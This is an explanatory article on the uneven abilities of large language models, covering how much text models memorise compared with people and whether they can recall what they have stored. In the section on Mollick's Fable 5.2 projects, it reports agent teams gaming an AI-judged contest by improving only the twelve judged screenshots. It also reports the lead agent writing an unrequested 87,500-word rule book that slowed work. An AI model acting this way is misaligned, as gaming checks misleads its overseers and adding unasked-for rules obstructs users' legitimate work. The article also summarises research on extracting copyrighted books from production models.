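# The Jagged Frontier of Large Language Models: Memorised Text and New Inferences

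## What does it mean to call AI ability jagged?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Such models run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models do some expert work about as well as experts, but they fail at other tasks that look no harder to people, or even much easier. Researchers use the term "jagged frontier" for the boundary between the tasks a model does well and those it does badly. The frontier is jagged because people can't predict which side a task falls on from how hard it seems to them.

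### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

The phrase became widely used because of an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026), first circulated as a working paper in September 2023, studied 758 of the firm's consultants, about 7% of those who do its individual consulting work. Each consultant first did a task without AI to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to three groups. One had no AI, another had GPT-4, the OpenAI model that was the most capable on the market at the time, and the third had GPT-4 along with videos and documents on how to write good instructions for it.

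The researchers gave 385 of the consultants work that they expected GPT-4 to do well. These consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch in 18 tasks, which included listing ten ideas, dividing up the footwear market, drafting a press release and writing a memo to motivate staff. The other 373 got a business case that the researchers had designed to make GPT-4 fail. They had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most room to grow, using a spreadsheet of figures and notes from interviews with insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

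| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence of the write-up, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

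On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work, did it 25.1% faster and earned quality scores about 32% higher. Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on the baseline task gained the most. On the brand case, the two AI groups together did worse than the group without AI by 19 percentage points, a gap the paper's abstract loosely describes as "19% less likely". The consultants who had received the overview did worst, though the difference between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level.

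The coherence scores are perhaps the more worrying result. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations clearer and more persuasive, even when the consultant had picked the wrong brand. A manager reading those reports would have had less reason to doubt them.

The experiment used only one brand case, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, and they had adjusted both sets of tasks over several rounds of pretests until each was on the intended side of the frontier. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how common tasks like the brand case are in ordinary work. It also measured people using a model, and part of the loss came from consultants relying on an answer they were able to check. The researchers did not include the idea of a jagged frontier in the plan they registered beforehand; it is their interpretation of the results.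 The experiment does show that trained people, doing familiar work with their bonuses at stake, could not reliably tell where GPT-4 would fail.

### Where the gaps lie in late 2026

GPT-4 is long out of date, but Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who worked on the experiment, has kept describing the frontier as it has moved. In April 2025, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, Mollick called OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 a form of "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He meant that the models were superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough that it often took a human expert to find out which areas those were.

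By November 2026, the pattern of AI strengths and weaknesses had changed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tried Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, on projects from several fields. Mollick asked whether an AI could match most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, and answered "almost". From one prompt, the model turned a tiny USB keyboard into a game console with six games, although Mollick could find no public instructions for doing this. It also wrote a plan for a small business that would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of MBA students. Mollick writes that the remaining jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact).

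A course on European literature shows the unevenness that remains. W. H. Auden taught it at the University of Michigan in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading, and Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for a fun version. The model did the research, had other copies of itself criticise every word and check claims against the sources, and produced a website covering 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors in it. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. When Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, the model wrote confident readings that ignored what Auden had said about the poem. The model noticed none of these faults itself, though each took minutes to fix once Mollick had pointed it out.

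The same thing happened on a larger scale when Mollick had Fable 5.2 direct teams of agents, each a copy of the model working on part of the job, to build three-dimensional worlds out of code. According to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, the agents made 328 worlds in the first two days, but the quality was uneven and ideas were repeated. Three teams had separately built whirlwinds of animals, using reindeer, manta rays and storks. Mollick told the system to stop building and polish what it had. The agents turned this into a contest in which AI judges compared twelve fixed screenshots of each world's old and new versions in a blind vote, and the new version had to win. The teams soon learned to improve only those twelve views, so the lead agent banned the practice and tightened the rules. By the next morning, the system had written an 84-section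 rule book that nobody had asked for. Twelve days later, the rule book had 204 sections and about 87,500 words, and approving one new world took most of a day.

A research paper that Fable 5.2 wrote grew in the same way. Every criticism led to another round of analysis and nothing was cut, until the paper reached 182 pages. Nearly every project had critics, fact-checkers or judges, and 新智元 reports that they found and patched faults but never checked whether the work had become too long or repetitive.

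This evidence is one user's testimony, without a control group or a score, and Mollick concedes that vague instructions may explain some of it. A human team told only to "polish" might also have produced a rule book. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a commentary on the essay, finds the demonstration convincing, assuming Mollick is honest, but could not afford to repeat any of it. Not everyone agrees that models have stopped making simple errors. Only weeks earlier, Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, wrote that they still do. The two views may be less opposed than they look, since Mollick was judging long projects in which agents check one another's work and have a fair chance of catching a slip that would spoil a single quick answer.

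### Where the idea comes from

People noticed long before language models that what is hard for machines differs from what is hard for people. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The word *jagged* came later, and more than one person arrived at it. On 25 July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted that he had come up with "jagged intelligence" to describe models that solve complex mathematical problems but get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces what followed. Three minutes later Mollick replied with a link to the consultants' paper, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across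 it before. By 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was talking about "artificial jagged intelligence".

According to Moravec's paradox, what is hard for us is easy for machines, and the reverse. Calling AI ability jagged means that no such rule holds. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes that a person who is good at one thing is usually good at similar things, but that we can't make the same inference about AI. She also warns that exams written for humans rest on the unstated assumption that the test-taker has not memorised thousands of books and much of the internet, so a model's score on a bar exam may be a poor guide to how it would do as a lawyer.

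Evidence for Moravec's paradox depends on which tasks researchers choose, and evidence for jaggedness could easily have the same weakness. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter, argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting. If they leave both out, the remaining tasks are bound to show the paradox. Much the same could be said of the 9.11 and 9.9 example, which people shared because it was funny. A list of striking failures shows that a model can be uneven, but not how uneven it is. Even a jaggedness index, which summarises the spread of a model's scores in one number, depends on the choice of tasks.

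### How a language model works

A model takes in and puts out units called tokens. A token is usually a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, but it can stand for anything. Bhatia set out to train a small model on the 15 puzzle, the four-by-four grid of sliding tiles, with a vocabulary of just 17 tokens, one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop for "solved". Sixteen tokens describe the starting board, and each token after that identifies the tile to slide. A model that learns to continue such sequences correctly is solving puzzles, even though it only predicts the next token.

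The model contains a neural network, a stack of layers that each transform a list of numbers and pass the result to the next layer. The model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, determine how each layer transforms its list. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion parameters.

Training begins with pretraining, the longest stage. The model receives a stretch of text with the end missing and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the text is "Steven Spielberg directed the film" and the next word is *Jaws*. A separate program adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that *Jaws* would have had a higher probability, then moves on to another piece of text. If the fact that Spielberg directed *Jaws* ends up in the model, it is a side effect of many small adjustments made to improve the model's predictions, not the result of someone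 entering it into a database.

Further training turns this predictor into something that answers questions. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, lists the stages that were standard by the start of that year. After pretraining came supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers, and then reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. With human feedback, the score reflects which answers people preferred. During 2025 the laboratories added a stage in which a program does the scoring, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematical problem or running code. Karpathy observes, in a passage Willison (2025) also quotes, that models trained this way learned to break problems into intermediate calculations without being shown how.

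A finished model's parameters don't change when someone asks it a question. The question passes once through all the layers, which produce probabilities for the next token. This run is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. That token is added to the text, and the longer text goes through the layers again, until the answer is complete. The model's context is everything it has to work on at a given moment: the question, any documents the user has supplied, and what the model has written so far. In the consultants' experiment, the interview notes that a consultant pasted in were part of the context, while anything GPT-4 had learned about brands in general was in its parameters.

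A model's output goes back into its context, so the model can write out intermediate steps before it answers and use them later. This written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, gives the model more forward passes to work on a problem and a place to store partial results.

### Storing, recalling and composing

The question "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" takes two facts to answer. Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*, and he was born in 1946. A model can fail on this question in three different ways.

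The model may never have stored one of the facts. A fact is stored, or encoded, if it is in the model's parameters, and the sign of this is that the model can complete it in a setting like the one where it was learned. For example, if a model is given the opening of an encyclopedia entry, "Steven Spielberg (born December 18,", and continues with 1946, that is a sign that it has stored the year. General patterns would narrow the range, since a man who was directing Hollywood films in 1975 was probably born between about 1910 and 1950. Memorisation is what the model holds beyond such patterns, about the particular texts it was trained on, which in this case is the exact year.

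A model may also have stored the fact but be unable to recall it. Recall means producing the fact when the question is worded differently from the text the model learned it from and doesn't include the answer as an option, as a multiple-choice test would. "What is Spielberg's year of birth?" is a suitable test, but "How long after the end of the Second World War was Spielberg born?" is not, because it also requires knowing when the war ended. People experience a similar gap when they can remember a song's lyrics only while the tune is playing.

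Or the model may recall each fact when asked for it separately and still fail to put them together. Putting them together is composition: deriving an answer that needs two or more facts, none of which states it alone. Each fact in the chain is a hop, which makes the *Jaws* question a two-hop question. Spielberg, whom the question never names, is its bridge entity. Written as functions, the question asks for

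birth year(director(*Jaws*)) = birth year(Spielberg) = 1946.

If the model has to answer immediately, it must get from *Jaws* to Spielberg and from Spielberg to his birth year in the single forward pass that produces the first token of the answer. If it can write first, it can state that "Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*". The name is then in the context, and the model only has to recall his birth year. The same model, with the same facts in its parameters, might fail in the first case and succeed in the second.

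A correct answer can also mislead. *Jaws* is so famous that some page in the training text probably mentions both the film and the year its director was born. A model could have learned the link between *Jaws* and 1946 directly, without going through Spielberg. Because of this possible shortcut, the question is useful as an illustration but not as a test. A fair test has to use facts that don't appear together in any text, and has to check first that the model can recall each one separately.

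The claim at issue is that language models are better than people at storing text but worse at combining it. If so, this would explain some of the jaggedness. A model would find an exam easy if people struggle with it only because there is so much to learn, but it could fail to make a small inference from two familiar facts that a person makes without noticing. Some people in the field suspect an even broader weakness. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

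The cases above only partly fit the claim. GPT-4 failed when it had to combine the spreadsheet with the interviews, but both were in its context, so that failure is not evidence about how well it combines facts stored in its parameters. The failure on the 204-section rule book does not look like a failure to join two facts. Even if the claim is true, then, other causes could explain much of the jagged frontier. The claim could also be half true, because how much a model stores and how well it combines what it stores are separate quantities, which researchers have to measure in different ways.

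## How much text does a language model store, compared with a person?

A language model's parameters and a person's brain store information differently, so we need a common unit to compare how much they hold. Researchers use the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of 1,024 equally likely ones takes ten such questions, so the choice carries ten bits. By this measure, even a fairly small language model can store more than a person appears to remember, but only a tiny fraction of what it reads in training.

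### Memorisation as compression

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can produce text it has never seen. The obvious test for memorisation, checking whether a model can reproduce a passage, is therefore not conclusive. Suppose a training document asks what 2 to the power of 100 is and answers 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model that later produces this number may have memorised the document, or it may have done the multiplication.

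Morris and colleagues define memorisation as compression. If two people have copies of the same model, one can send the other a text in fewer bits wherever the model predicts the next word well. A technique called arithmetic coding comes very close to the greatest possible saving. If the model gives the whole text a probability of *p*, the message takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a text with a probability of one half takes one bit and a text with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The model has memorised a text to the extent that using the model shortens the message.

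Part of the saving has nothing to do with the particular text, because any model that knows English can shorten an English sentence. To separate the two, the researchers bring in a reference model, which represents the general patterns in texts of that kind. If H(x) is the length of the shortest description of a text x, and H(x | A) is its length for someone who already has A, then

total information about x in the model = H(x) − H(x | model)

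memorisation = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and model)

generalisation = total − memorisation.

Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a text, so the researchers estimate its length as −log₂ *p*. Where both models are available, they use the higher of the two probabilities.

For example, someone who knew nothing about Steven Spielberg would need about 10 bits to pick his birth year out of a thousand. A reference model that assigns equal probability to the 40 or so years that general patterns allow would need 5.3 bits. If the trained model gives 1946 a probability of 90%, it needs only 0.15 bits. The trained model therefore holds about 9.8 bits of information on the year, of which 5.2 are memorisation and 4.6 are generalisation.

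### How many bits fit in a parameter?

To measure how much a model can store in total, Morris and colleagues needed data with no general patterns to learn. They generated strings of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits of information and each string carries 704. A model can predict such a string better than chance only by storing some of it.

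The researchers trained models with the same design as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on larger and larger sets of these strings. The models were small, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They memorised small sets completely, but once the sets were large enough, adding more strings did not increase the amount they stored. The researchers took this maximum as the model's capacity. It grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits for each, so a model with a million parameters could hold the equivalent of about 5,100 strings.

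Each parameter took up 16 bits of memory, so less than a quarter of that space went to storing the strings. When the researchers doubled the memory to 32 bits, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are minimums, because training doesn't always find the best settings for the parameters.

Other researchers have found lower numbers. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits per parameter, although they adapted their method from Morris and colleagues and also used random data.

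The estimates differ largely because the researchers counted different things. In the experiment with random strings, all 64 tokens in each string counted. Song and Ye gave their models a four-token input, such as two numbers with a division sign and an equals sign, and attached a random label to it, but counted only the label. With a vocabulary of 115 tokens, a label carries just under 7 bits, compared with 704 for one of the random strings. The model still has to use some of its parameters to tell thousands of inputs apart, which the estimate doesn't include. An estimate of factual knowledge is stricter in a different way, because it counts a birth date once however many sentences it appears in and excludes the wording of those sentences.

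The models also differed, since Song and Ye used networks with only two layers and a somewhat different internal design. Even among the 16-bit models that Morris and colleagues tested, capacity ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter, depending on the number and width of the layers. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the studies each one explains. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is therefore not a universal constant, though the estimates agree to within a factor of five.

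### When the text outgrows the model

Real text is full of patterns, so a model can learn those patterns instead of storing the text word by word. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, after carefully removing duplicates. With a small training set, the models memorised the passages. As the set approached a model's capacity, the model's predictions on new text got worse. Once the set exceeded that capacity, those predictions improved rapidly and the model memorised less about each passage.

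One explanation is that a model with no room left for individual passages has to save space by storing what they have in common. The researchers also gave models the first half of a passage and checked whether they could complete it. Models with very small training sets completed every passage. Models with large enough training sets did no better on passages from their training than on passages they had never seen, so a correct completion was a sign of good prediction rather than memory.

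Song and Ye's work complicates this explanation. They trained models on modular division, in which numbers go round in a circle like the hours on a clock. For a given circle size, the models were trained on half of the possible questions and tested on the other half. With a circle of 113 numbers, the training answers come to about 43,000 bits, so a model storing 0.785 bits per parameter would need about 55,000 parameters to memorise them. But slightly smaller models reached near-perfect accuracy on both halves, so they must have learned something more compact than a list of answers.

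Models with a little more than 55,000 parameters had room for the whole list, but they also learned the rule straight away. Only larger models memorised the answers first and worked out the rule later, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye's explanation is that larger models memorise faster, and past a certain size they can memorise the list before they can find the rule. A model can therefore generalise first because training reaches the rule sooner, even when it has room to memorise the whole list.

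The two experiments suggest that ample storage capacity can delay a model's learning of a rule, which is relevant to the idea that models store a lot and infer little. But learning a rule from thousands of examples differs from combining two unrelated facts, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

### Whole books

Large training sets leave little room for individual passages, and on average large models have memorised hardly any text, but there are some remarkable exceptions. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used 200 books to test 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several companies have used for training.

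The researchers counted 50 tokens of a book as memorised if the model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of reproducing them exactly. To reach that threshold, the model has to give the right token a probability of about 87% on average across all 50. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, had memorised only about 0.6% of passages from Books3. But it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and could produce a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

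The table shows how much of a book lies in passages that a model reproduces with a probability of at least 1%, 10% or 50%. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books in training.

| Book and model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
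| *Harry Potter*, Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

If the model reproduces a passage half the time, anyone who has the model can compress that passage to one bit. For more than two-fifths of *Harry Potter*, they can therefore compress each run of 50 tokens to one bit or less.

To check whether the models could be guessing, the researchers tested them on books published in 2025, after the training of Llama 3.1 had ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the test. In one of the novels, no other passage had even a one in a thousand trillion chance of being generated.

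How much a model memorises depends only partly on its number of parameters. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 memorised much less than the 70-billion version. Llama 1 65B is almost as large as Llama 3.1 70B but memorised far less of *Harry Potter*. A book's fame probably matters too, because quotations and copies of famous books appear all over the web. Morris and colleagues removed such duplicates from their data. Cooper and colleagues expected models to memorise more of popular books for this reason and deliberately included some, so their 200 titles aren't a representative sample. Llama 3.1 70B memorised less than 2% of most books in the sample, but more than 10% of many others.

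Tests that require an exact match also miss some of what a model has stored. A model may reproduce a sentence with a different spelling or a missing space, which suggests memory as strongly as a perfect copy does. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to five changes in 50 tokens. This raised the share of Wikipedia passages counted as memorised by OLMo 2 32B, an open model, from 1.42% to 2.57%. The increase was larger in bigger models. For *The Great Gatsby*, the looser test added 76 passages with the smallest version of Llama 2 and 1,606 with the largest, which has ten times as many parameters.

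Commercial models have memorised some books just as thoroughly. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They recovered 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3, but only 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. That low figure reflects the model's safeguards and is weak evidence of how much of the book it stores. The researchers also used different settings for each model, so the percentages don't show which model stores the most.

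The researchers tried eleven books that are still in copyright, mainly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. Most attempts recovered 10% of the text or less, though *Harry Potter* was again an exception. But they obtained almost all of four books, two of them in copyright, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People can also memorise a book, as many Muslims do with the Qur'an, but it takes years of deliberate effort.

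### How much people remember

Estimates of human memory start either from the brain's anatomy or from what people can show they remember, because nobody can read out the contents of a brain. The psychologist Thomas Landauer took the second approach in 1986. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured how much information came out.

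Landauer analysed his own and other people's experiments, in which participants read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. They were tested on the material minutes or days later, in many cases with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so even a vague memory could help. Often a second group took the test without having seen the material, and Landauer subtracted what this group got right by guessing. The subtraction serves much the same purpose as the reference model in the compression definition, because it removes whatever a person could infer without having seen the material.

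Landauer then divided the amount people remembered by the time they had spent learning, and got close to 2 bits per second for words, pictures and music. For someone awake 16 hours a day, this comes to about 42 million bits a year, or nearly 3 billion in 70 years. Landauer's own estimate was on the order of a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Merkle warns that the figure is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

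*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) also describes other methods that Landauer tried. In one, he supposed that the brain gives every picture a random code and calculated how long the codes would have to be to explain how well people recognise pictures they have seen. He got 10 to 14 bits per picture, and a much larger study by Brady and colleagues later got 13.8. In another, he used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew and multiplied this by the 30 to 50 bits it takes to specify the sound of a word. All of these methods gave results of the same order of magnitude.

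People also act on information slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. For example, a skilled typist copying a manuscript makes ten keystrokes a second, but English is so predictable that each keystroke carries only about one bit. This doesn't confirm Landauer's estimate of two bits per second, since typing is a different task from remembering, but it makes a rate of a few bits per second less surprising.

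Estimates based on anatomy are far higher. AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) suggests that the brain probably stores 10 to 100 terabytes, at least 80,000 times Landauer's estimate. Such figures typically come from counting synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and assuming that each can hold a few bits. Merkle objects that the brain is highly redundant and that we don't know how many of its synapses contribute to memory.

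The two kinds of estimate also measure different things. Landauer's billion bits are an estimate of how much people have shown that they remember, not of how much a brain could hold. He made this distinction in the title of *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988), his reply to a critique of his work called *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Both were published in *Cognitive Science*.

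Mollica and Piantadosi asked the narrower question of how much information an adult has to learn to know English. For each part of the language, they estimated how uncertain a learner would be before and after learning it, and took the difference. Their best guess for the total is about 12.5 million bits, which is about 1% of Landauer's figure and slightly more than a standard floppy disk holds.

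Almost all of the information a person stores about language is the meanings of words. If an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms, and each meaning has about 300 dimensions worth one bit each, the meanings take up 12 million bits. The sounds of the words add 400,000 bits, word frequencies add 80,000, and speech sounds add 750. Grammar needs fewer than 700 bits. These are rough estimates, and the total could be as low as 800,000 bits or as high as 41 million. The number for meaning is the least certain, because there is no accepted theory of what a word's meaning consists of.

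At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 3.5 million parameters could store 12.5 million bits. Language models are thousands of times larger, so knowledge of the language can take up only a small part of their capacity, unless they store it much less efficiently than the estimate assumes. Most of the rest is available for knowledge about the world and for memorised text.

### The comparison

Consider a model with 8 billion parameters, such as the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3. At 3.6 bits per parameter it can store

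8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits,

which is about 29 times Landauer's estimate for a person. Divided by eight, it comes to 3.6 gigabytes. *The Great Gatsby* has about 270,000 characters. At one bit per character, a billion bits would hold about 3,700 books of that length and 28.8 billion bits would hold about 106,000.

The model's capacity is tiny, however, compared with the text it is trained on. Morris and colleagues give the size of that text as 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. That is half a byte per token, less than a single letter normally takes, so the figure makes sense only as the size of the text after compression. Even when compressed, the text is nearly 2,000 times larger than the model's capacity. The model can store an average of 0.002 bits per token. A person who reads four words a second and remembers 2 bits per second keeps half a bit per word, or more than 200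 times as much. The model stores more in total because it is trained on far more text than a person reads.

To test how far we can trust the factor of 29, the table repeats the calculation with the lower estimates of bits per parameter, and also with a person who remembers ten times as much as Landauer thought.

| Bits per parameter | Capacity of 8 billion parameters | Compared with 1 billion bits | Compared with 10 billion bits |
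|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits | 29 times | 2.9 times |
| 2 | 16 billion bits | 16 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.785 | 6.3 billion bits | 6.3 times | 0.6 times |

The model stores more than a person unless we combine the lowest estimate for models with the highest one for people. The margin is wider for larger models. With 70 billion parameters, even the lowest estimate is 55 billion bits.

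All the direct measurements of capacity come from small models, though. The largest that Morris and colleagues filled with random strings had 20 million parameters, and the model in this calculation has 400 times as many. They tested the figure indirectly on larger models. From a model's capacity and the size of its training set, they predicted how well a simple test could detect whether a passage had been in the training text, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the predictions were 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 for three sizes of training set, and the results were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For a model with 125 million parameters, the middle result was further off, at 0.66 compared with a prediction of 0.75. These results give some reason to think that capacity keeps growing in proportion to model size, but nobody has measured it directly in a model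 with 8 billion parameters.

The comparison also sets the model's capacity, 28.8 billion bits, against Landauer's estimate of what people actually hold, a billion bits. A model comes close to its capacity only if it sees the same material many times. Song and Ye found that their models needed about 37 passes through the data to memorise random labels that filled a tenth of their capacity, and about 3,100 passes when the labels filled half of it. After Morris and colleagues showed one of their models each of 8 million random strings about 250 times, it had stored only a little over half as much as it did from smaller sets. A large model sees most of its training text only a few times, so it may store little of the rarer detail.

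If we instead compare the model's capacity with the brain's, the brain's is larger. The 10 to 100 terabytes that AI Impacts gives for the brain would be roughly 3,000 to 30,000 times what the model could hold. It is therefore safer to say that models store more than people remember than to say that they have more capacity than a brain. What people remember is the more useful comparison for the jagged frontier, because someone taking a bar exam can use only what they remember.

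Landauer's estimate also covers much more than text, including pictures and music. A person must therefore remember less than a billion bits of text, so the model's lead in text is probably larger than calculated. However, he didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle, which must take up some memory but which no text-only model has.

His figure counts memories that people could recognise but not produce themselves, because participants could get credit for picking the right answer from a list. The compression definition similarly counts a fact as stored even if the model [cannot recall it when asked in different words].

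## Can a model recall what it has stored?

A user can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model never stored the fact or can't recall it, and the two failures have different remedies. A larger model or more training text may fill gaps in its stored knowledge, but neither necessarily makes stored facts easier to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, Google Research, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes the two failures. In the strongest models tested, most errors were failures to recall stored facts.

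### Ten questions about one fact

The researchers took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which are very likely to be in a model's training text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, chose the facts and wrote ten questions about each, using web searches to weed out ambiguous ones. If four of the strongest models all failed the same question about a fact, the researchers then checked that fact by hand. They removed 43 facts after these checks.

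One of the facts comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed in 1985 with three former members of Friends Again. Two of the ten questions test encoding. In one, the model receives the article up to just before Paterson's name and has to continue it. In the other, the same text is followed by a question asking who the bassist was.

Four questions test recall without giving the model the article. Two ask for the bassist, once in the article's wording and once in everyday wording. The other two reverse this and ask which band Paterson formed. The last four questions repeat these as multiple choice to test recognition.

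Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI answered every question eight times with written reasoning and eight times without, giving about 4.5 million answers. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. It counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and as knowing the fact if it passes all four recall questions. Written reasoning is not allowed on the encoding questions because it might let a model work out the answer from other facts.

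### Stored but out of reach

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%. But without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 34%. With written reasoning, these figures fell to 11% and 12%.

Calderon and colleagues put each fact into one of five classes. The table illustrates each class with the same example, that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. It also gives the percentage of all facts in each class for three models. Gemma 3 27B is a smaller Google model whose parameters anyone can download.

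| Class | What the model would do with the Oasis fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Can't complete the article with "the Boardwalk" and can't answer the recall questions | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Completes the article, but fails at least one recall question even with written reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Direct recall | Completes the article and passes all four recall questions at once | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
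| Recall with written reasoning | Completes the article, but passes all four recall questions only if it can first write, for instance, about the band's early days in Manchester | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Inference without encoding | Can't complete the article, but works out the answer because Oasis came from Manchester and the Boardwalk put on new bands there | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Large models fail for different reasons from small ones. Between the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) and the largest (27 billion), encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Google Research's August summary of the work (Calderon and Yona, 2026), concludes that further gains in accuracy may come less from larger models than from better use of what models already store.

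The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between storage and recall, because a model needs to pass only one of two questions to count as having encoded a fact, but all four to count as knowing it. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed both questions in the article's direction for 83% and both reversed questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. GPT-5 will therefore answer a single one of these questions correctly more often than the figure for direct recall suggests.

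The encoding questions also come with about 100 words of the article, which might help a model guess. But the smallest Gemma 3 model got the same text and had encoded only 14% of the facts by this test, so the text rarely reveals the answer. A larger model may be better at guessing, though. The very high encoding rates apply to facts from Wikipedia, which many other websites repeat, so models may still store only a tiny fraction of all their training text.

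Recall was much worse for obscure facts. The researchers compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. This difference may explain some of the jagged frontier, because two questions can look equally easy to someone who doesn't know how often their answers appear in the training text.

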